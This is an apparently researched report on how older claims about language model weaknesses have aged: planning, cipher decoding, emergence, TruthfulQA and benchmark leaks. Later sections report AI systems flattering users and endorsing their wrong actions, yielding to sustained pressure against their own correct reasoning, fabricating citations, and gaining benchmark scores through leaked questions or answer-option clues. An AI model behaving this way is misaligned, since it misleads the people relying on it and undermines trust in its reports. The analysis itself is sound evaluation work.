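Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1-preview was a great advance, but pointed out that conventional planning programs solve all these problems faster and more cheaply, and guarantee a correct plan. They did not withdraw the older claim, because they regard o1 as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model", which may search through possible plans in a way that ordinary language models don't. This distinction is reasonable if the question is what next-word prediction can do without extra reasoning. But people who cite PlanBench usually mean the AI products they can use, and leading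 products now include this kind of reasoning. In that sense, the claim that AI systems can't solve the original Blocksworld problems has been false since 2024.

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on tasks from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established planning program. All three models did worse when the wording was disguised, though the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found with older models. The results can't be compared directly with PlanBench scores because the tasks were new, but they do show that progress extended beyond Blocksworld.

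### Sensitivity to probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to predict the next word should produce common word sequences more accurately than rare ones, even when the task is purely mechanical. One of their tests was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was probable English and only 13% when it was improbable.

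Two later studies, each with some of the same researchers, tested shift ciphers again. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 write out its reasoning while decoding single words. McCoy and colleagues (2024) then tested o1-preview:

| Model and test | Improbable answers | Probable answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original study | 13% | 51% | 38 points |
| GPT-4, written reasoning, single words | 26% | 70% | 44 points |
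| o1-preview | 47% | 92% | 45 points |

The 2023 paper's claim concerned the gap, which remained even as overall performance rose. By the Stanford measure, o1-preview's e is 45/38, or about 1.2, so the effect was at least as strong as before. Anyone who used the paper to argue that language models can't decode simple ciphers would have been wrong about o1-preview. The middle row used a different kind of message, so only the direction of its result can be compared with the other two rows.

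The original paper also claimed that models do worse on rare versions of common tasks. Here o1-preview improved much more, for example at forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, but McCoy and colleagues concluded that the general pattern remained. The model also used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer or the task was common, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

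These results are from 2024, and o1-preview's results don't show how large the gap is in 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is from the Stanford study, in which later models no longer had difficulty with arithmetic in unusual bases, another rare version of a common task. This suggests that the half of the claim about rare tasks holds less well for newer models, but it is little evidence about improbable answers. As accuracy approaches 100% on both kinds of message, the gap on this cipher has to close, and testing the underlying claim would then require messages that are longer or harder to decode.

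### Sudden abilities in larger models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit addition, scores stayed near zero or at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. This worried some people because it meant that nobody could predict from small models what a larger one could do.

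Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, its score is p⁵:

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
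| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores seemed to rise steadily with model size instead of staying low for a long time and then climbing. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

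Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's first author, replied in a blog post that an exact match is often what matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a user who needs correct sums does see a sudden change. Both views can be right, because partial credit makes progress easier to predict and exact match shows when a model becomes useful.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave another explanation, which doesn't depend on the scoring rule. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles popular benchmarks, such as multiple-choice exams. This is not contamination, because the benchmark questions needn't be in the data, and it isn't cheating either. But it can leave two models differing in how much they have been trained on the format, as well as in what they can do.

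The team compared more than 50 open-weight models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with November 2023 as the dividing line between older and newer models. It described the scores with a formula of this form:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

r is the score from guessing, and C is the amount of computation used to train the model. Below the threshold c, models do no better than guessing. Above it, their scores rise at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K.

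The researchers then fine-tuned every model, old and new, on the same task-specific data before testing it again. For MMLU they used a separate set of multiple-choice questions, and for GSM8K they used other collections of worked math problems. The newer models no longer had a significant advantage after this, which suggests that the older ones had done worse mostly because they lacked practice at the task.

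Without training on task data, small models scored no better than guessing on MMLU, and scores began to rise only above a certain scale, c. The more task data the models received, the lower c became, so smaller models also did better than chance and scores rose more smoothly with scale. At least part of the apparent emergence therefore came from larger models picking up the question format without being specifically trained on it.

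The 2022 observations were still accurate, since the smaller models did fail as people used them at the time. Someone who wants to know what a released model will do without further training should also test it without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning matters when researchers want to explain an improvement. Suppose a 2021 model scores 40% on an old benchmark and a new one scores 70%. If the older model reaches 60% after fine-tuning on the task, 20 of the 30 points may reflect a lack of training on the task rather than weaker ability. To find out, researchers have to fine-tune the newer model on the same data, since it may also improve.

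Fine-tuning every model requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, which excludes many closed models and most retired ones. The 2024 comparison also included no models larger than about 70 billion parameters and no reasoning models like o1. It explains much of the progress on two benchmarks among the open models of 2023 and 2024, but it can't show how much of the later progress on PlanBench or the cipher came from training on similar tasks.

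## How claims about truthfulness held up

In the TruthfulQA paper, Lin and colleagues also suggested that making models larger was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than fine-tuning them with a goal other than imitating text from the web. Developers have since done both, so a higher score today doesn't show which helped. To find out, researchers have to look separately at base models, which have only learned to predict text, and chat models, which have had further training (post-training) to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

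### Inverse scaling and its reversal

TruthfulQA was an early example of inverse scaling. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, later offered money for other tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, presents 11 datasets from the contest and suggests four possible causes:

- The model repeats memorized text instead of following the prompt.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training data.
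- It does an easier task that resembles the intended one.
- It is misled by examples in the prompt that are correct but suggest the wrong rule.

The second cause is the one that Lin and colleagues had proposed for TruthfulQA.

Some of these trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the 11 prize tasks. On six of them, performance fell with size up to a point and then rose. With one worked example in the prompt, every inverse trend became flat or U-shaped. When the models also wrote out their reasoning, many of the U-shaped trends became steady improvement.

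The mirror question shows how a U shape could arise. A small model may have learned too little to give a definite answer, a medium one may have learned the superstition, and a large one may also have learned that it is a superstition. Researchers who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that truthfulness declines with size. McKenzie also reports the opposite pattern, where performance rises and then falls, so an improvement in the models tested so far may not continue either.

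In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post, Owain Evans, James Chua and Stephanie Lin report that TruthfulQA scores, which originally fell as models got larger, now appear to improve with size, even among base models. Base models still score well below chat models of the same general ability, which suggests that post-training made a large difference. This supports the 2021 advice, although size seems to have helped more than the original results implied.

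However, the original finding concerned written answers, and Evans, Chua and Lin say it is unclear how written answers would change with model size in a rigorous test without worked examples. The results could differ for written answers because a model can decline to give one. OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* (2024) summarises a study in *Nature* of the GPT, Llama and BLOOM model families. The larger, more refined models were more accurate, but they avoided fewer questions, so wrong answers made up a greater share of the responses that weren't correct.

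Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Truthful by TruthfulQA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Larger | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

The larger model has more factual knowledge, but it is less truthful under TruthfulQA's scoring rule, which counts declining to answer as truthful. Inverse scaling could therefore disappear from the multiple-choice task but continue in written answers.

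Some papers still cite the 2021 trend as a general fact. *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) says in the present tense that TruthfulQA shows larger models to be less truthful. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites it as a sign that such problems may grow with scale. Its experiments examine a different trend, in which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer, so they don't show whether larger models are still less truthful.

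*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports newer evidence of inverse scaling, but only on some of the questions in each benchmark. The share of such questions ranged from 3.9% in the science and mathematics part of MMLU to 11.3% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, so a larger model can do worse on them and still do much better overall. On these questions, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68% and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. The paper calls the effect very large, but calculating it only on questions that show inverse scaling exaggerates its size.

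### Later TruthfulQA scores

To update the 58% figure, researchers would need written answers to all 817 questions, scored by people or by a judge model with known error rates. A brief literature search found no such run, and no multiple-choice run of all 817 questions, on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, but it may have missed some.

The high scores people quote come from the multiple-choice task. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), which criticises this task, lists 80.8% as the best result as of November 2024, along with 95.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 256 worked examples in the prompt. If those examples came from the benchmark, at most 561 questions were left for testing, and the prompt contained 256 examples showing that the popular answer tends to be wrong, while GPT-3 was tested without any such examples.

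Other studies changed the task or the questions in different ways. *EdgeJury* (2026), which combines several small models into one system, used all 817 questions but asked for a letter from A to E. It marked a reply as wrong if the program couldn't extract exactly one letter. *KatotohananQA* (2025) tested some of the leading models of 2025, but on a truthfulness test in Filipino with two options per question. This table compares them with the 2021 study and two other runs:

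| Source | Models | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-3 and three other families | written answers, rated by people | 817 |
| AIMS | 150 open-weight models | probability of each option | 817 |
| *EdgeJury* | small models | choice of a letter | 817 |
| *TriEval* | three small open models | choice of a letter | first 60 |
| *KatotohananQA* | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four others | choice between two answers | Filipino test |

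None of the later runs can be compared with the 58%. The AIMS data come closest to the original multiple-choice task, if the leaderboard used the original prompt. The first 60 questions in *TriEval* are not a random sample, so they may be easier or harder than the rest. *KatotohananQA* told the models to answer truthfully and scientifically, which may have raised their scores, as the helpful prompt did for GPT-3.

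Even studies that collect written answers may score them differently. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) lists several methods, including one that compares the wording of a response with the reference answers:

score = greatest similarity to a true answer − greatest similarity to a false answer

A reply such as "You will not have seven years of bad luck" is true but could get a low score because its wording is close to the false reference answer. The paper warns that verdicts from the original judge models aren't directly comparable with its own evaluation of written answers.

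Whether TruthfulQA is saturated also depends on which models are tested. Bang and colleagues call it saturated, while the AIMS page lists its version as not saturated. Both may be right, since the AIMS table contains only models from an early leaderboard of open-weight systems.

### Finding the right option without the question

Turner criticizes the common practice of showing a model all the options at once. The multiple-choice version pairs one correct answer with four or five false ones. Lin and colleagues originally wrote many of these reference answers as paraphrases of each other, so that a written response would be likely to match one. In a multiple-choice test, a model can use the paraphrases as clues to the correct answer.

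Suppose a model sees these invented options but not the question:

- You will have seven years of bad luck
- You will have bad luck
- You will be unlucky for a long time
- The mirror breaks into pieces

The last option stands out because the others all say much the same thing. The first option also can't be the only correct one, because if you have seven years of bad luck, you have bad luck.

Turner had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply both rules without seeing the questions. In one call, the model picked out the options that don't imply any other option. In another, it picked out the odd ones. A program then chose at random from the smaller group. According to Turner, this method would score 79.6% if the model applied both rules perfectly. It actually scored 66.6%, compared with 17–20% for guessing among five or six options. This shows that a model could get a high score without knowing the facts, but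 not that the models with published scores did so.

The flaw doesn't affect the original multiple-choice results of 2021, because those models never saw the options side by side.

### The two-option version

Evans, Chua and Lin responded by making a version with one correct and one false answer per question. They chose the false answers by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in length and format. They also removed outdated questions. *DISCO* (2025), which uses this version to test a way of steering models, reports that 791 questions remain. Scores on the new version therefore reflect a different task and a slightly different set of questions.

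Evans, Chua and Lin compared models on both versions and found very similar performance. Nearly all the models did better with two options. If the extra options had given useful clues, capable models should have done better with more options. The authors concluded that models probably hadn't exploited the flaw much and that past results were likely valid, but they recommended the new version because future models might exploit the flaw.

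This argument rules out heavy use of the clues, but not moderate use. A model that guesses is right half the time with two options and only a fifth of the time with five. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest:

| Test | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 | 80% |
| Five options, pure guessing | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 | 68% |
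| Five options, clues work 45% of the time | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.45 | 78% |
| Five options, clues work 66.6% of the time | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.666 | 87% |

In the third row, the clues add ten points, but the score is still lower than with two options. The model would score higher with five options only if the clues worked more than half the time. A more direct test would be to show each model the options without the question and see how far it scores above chance.

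The new version may also contain clues to which answer is true. *judging by the cover*, a project on surface patterns in test data, trained a simple classifier to tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones by features of the text. It used 790 pairs of answers, probably from the two-option version, and had to remove 314 pairs to bring the classifier close to chance. Evans, Chua and Lin's matching by hand apparently didn't remove all of these patterns, though it is unclear whether language models use them.

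### Fresh questions in the style of TruthfulQA

Leaked questions are a separate problem. To test for them, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote a new set of questions, Retro-Misconceptions, without using language models. They modelled it on the questions in TruthfulQA's misconceptions category that Lin and colleagues had not filtered against GPT-3, because they couldn't repeat that filtering without the original model.

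The new questions had to pass four tests of similarity:

- **Difficulty:** three models whose training data ended before TruthfulQA's release did about equally well on both sets. GPT-NeoX differed by 1.3 points, Babbage-002 by 1.2 and Davinci-002 by 3.3.
- **Meaning:** a program that represents the meaning of each text as numbers found no significant difference in how similar the questions were to each other.
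- **Machine classification:** BERT, a small language model trained to tell the sets apart, was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
- **Human judgment:** people saw three questions at a time and tried to find the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models from 2024 and earlier, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Mistral and Gemma. They showed each model all the options, changed their order and repeated the question until one option was clearly ahead. Some models scored up to 16 points higher on the old questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

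An earlier study found separate evidence that these three models had seen TruthfulQA. It hid one wrong option in each question and asked the model to fill it in. Mistral reproduced the exact text 15% of the time, GPT-4 12% and GPT-3.5 10%. Mistral also had the smallest gap, but three models are too few to show a pattern.

The gaps for single models are uncertain because the sets are small. TruthfulQA's misconceptions category has only 100 questions, and Haimes and colleagues left some of them out. If a model scored 80% on 100 old questions and 69% on 100 new ones, the 11-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The sets may also differ in difficulty, even though they passed the difficulty test. Davinci-002's result had an uncertainty of eight points, and the test used three weak models, so it could have missed questions that are harder only for strong models.

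Haimes and colleagues attribute the statistically significant gaps to "evaluation gaming", by which they mean any process, deliberate or not, that raises scores without improving practical performance. Their new questions can't be used to test current models for leaks because parts of the set have been online since January 2024.

The two-option study and the fresh-question study tested for different problems. The two-option version reuses the old questions, so a model that remembers the answers can do well on both versions. A model that uses clues in the options can do well on both the old and the fresh questions, because they share a format. The finding that models didn't rely heavily on such clues is therefore compatible with an 11-point gap from leaked questions. Evans, Chua and Lin's broader statement that past results are likely valid goes too far if it covers leaks as well.

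A correction of 10 or 16 points would matter when ranking models, but it would bring back inverse scaling only if larger models gained much more from leaks than smaller ones. A study of leaks would have to test models of several sizes from the same family to find out.

### Invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fabricated. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that invented references were rare, though some models still produced them. This is a much closer comparison than most later TruthfulQA runs provide, because the prompts were the same and a reference either exists or doesn't.

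Yet fabricated references have become more common in published papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, which The Decoder covered in *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The audit found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 by the end of 2025, and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz and his colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four large databases.

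Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone, far more than the 4,046 the biomedical audit found in more than three years. Yin's study also covered preprints in other fields, but both studies examined about 2.5 million papers, so their methods must also differ greatly in how many cases they catch. Both found that the number of invented citations has risen sharply.

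These audits are consistent with the re-test. The number of fake references in papers depends on how often authors use AI to find references, how often the AI invents one, and how often nobody notices. Suppose models once suggested 100 references to a group of authors, and 55 were fake. If the models now suggest 2,000 and only 5% are fake, the number of fakes rises from 55 to 100.

Papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so authors probably submitted the papers published in early 2026 during the summer or autumn of 2025, before the newest models in the re-test came out. UA.News reports that Topaz named wider use of language models, including older ones, as the probable reason for the increase. The audits can't prove that AI caused it, and Topaz's team also considered paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers, as a possible cause.

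Authors may not know that a model has added a reference. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* describes how an AI app that Topaz was using to polish a paper inserted a fake reference, which got through several rounds of review before an editor noticed it. A re-test that asks only for literature reviews would miss errors that models introduce when editing.

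### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Earlier models would abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it, a finding that Queen and Zou classify as expired. But models have become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers. For example, a model might review the same poem more warmly if the user says they love it.

This fits the pattern among the 50 findings, in which failures at tasks with a right answer faded sooner than failures at tasks without one, such as reviewing a poem. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* that makes a similar distinction between agreeing with false facts and approving of a person's actions. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-5, and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also approved of the writer's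 actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Users preferred the flattering models, which gives developers little reason to change them.

Even the finding that no longer holds may reappear in longer conversations. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026), a language model played a stubborn user who was wrong, arguing with seven models for up to 25 turns and adapting to their replies. The test had 100 questions with a false assumption and 100 requests for something unethical. All seven models gave in more often as the conversations got longer.

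Part of this increase is to be expected. If a model has a chance q of giving in on each turn, its chance of having given in at least once after t turns is:

1 − (1 − q)^t

If a model has a 2% chance of giving in on each turn, the chance that it gives in at least once is 2% after one turn and 40% after 25. A model can therefore look almost perfect in a test with one challenge and still be unreliable in a long argument. In real models, the chance may vary from turn to turn, and an emotional appeal may work better than repetition. Huang found that emotional appeals were the tactic most strongly associated with sycophancy.

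Information about the user can also affect how often a model agrees with them. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of context from 38 users. Profiles summarising a model's stored information about a user produced the largest increases in agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models and types of context. A re-test that asks every question in a new, empty conversation can therefore underestimate the sycophancy that regular users experience, even if it reproduces the original experiment exactly.

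### Snowballing errors

When a model makes a false statement early in an answer, it may add more false statements that fit the first. Researchers call this snowballing. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, claims that snowballing gets worse with model size and that larger models are therefore less reliable. Chakrabarti checked the individual claims in long answers from 11 open-weight models in three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

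The data show something narrower. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a test of long factual answers. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's estimates:

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported claims at the end | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
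| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The relative increase is about 11 times as large for the largest model as for the smallest, but the largest model makes fewer unsupported claims at both the start and the end. The relative increase rises with model size mainly because the starting rate falls. In percentage points, the increase shows no clear trend from 1.7 billion parameters upwards.

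Snowballing itself seems to be real. In the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was more likely to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. The error rate after a supported claim was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. Multiplying these figures gives an error rate after an unsupported claim of about 80% for the smallest model and 50% for the largest, so the largest model is still right more often, even though an earlier mistake affects it more.

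On the other two tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a smaller share of supported claims overall than the 14-billion-parameter one (65.1% against 67.2%, and 37.1% against 42.3%). The larger model did better in most other comparisons within a family. The study is therefore good evidence that the later parts of a long answer deserve more checking, but not that larger models are again less truthful. It also doesn't cover the largest commercial models.

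### One kind of falsehood at a time

A model can give a false answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, repeats a common misconception or fits its answer to what the user would like to hear. Training that removes one of these causes may leave the others unchanged. Evans, Chua and Lin explain that a good TruthfulQA score requires both background knowledge and what they call a truthful orientation, and that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of truthfulness.

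Huang's results show that a model can give a false answer even when its written reasoning contains the correct position. This often happened when models gave in to the stubborn user, and more knowledge would not have prevented those false answers. A model can also invent details about something it has no information on. Bang and colleagues give the example of a question about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. TruthfulQA's questions about superstitions and misconceptions wouldn't reveal this failure, because a model that describes the store's unique collections is not repeating a popular myth.

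How much users benefit from an improvement depends on what they ask. Suppose 5% of a person's questions concern common misconceptions and the rest concern obscure facts. If an older model gives false answers to 42% of the misconception questions and a newer one to 5%, but both get 30% of the others wrong, the overall share of false answers falls only from 30.6% to 28.8%.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) tests models on short questions about obscure facts, without tools to look up the answers. It reports accuracy on all questions and accuracy on those the model tried to answer. If a model attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, the two figures are 45% and 90%. A model that attempts all 100 and gets 60 right answers more questions correctly, but it also makes 40 false statements instead of five.
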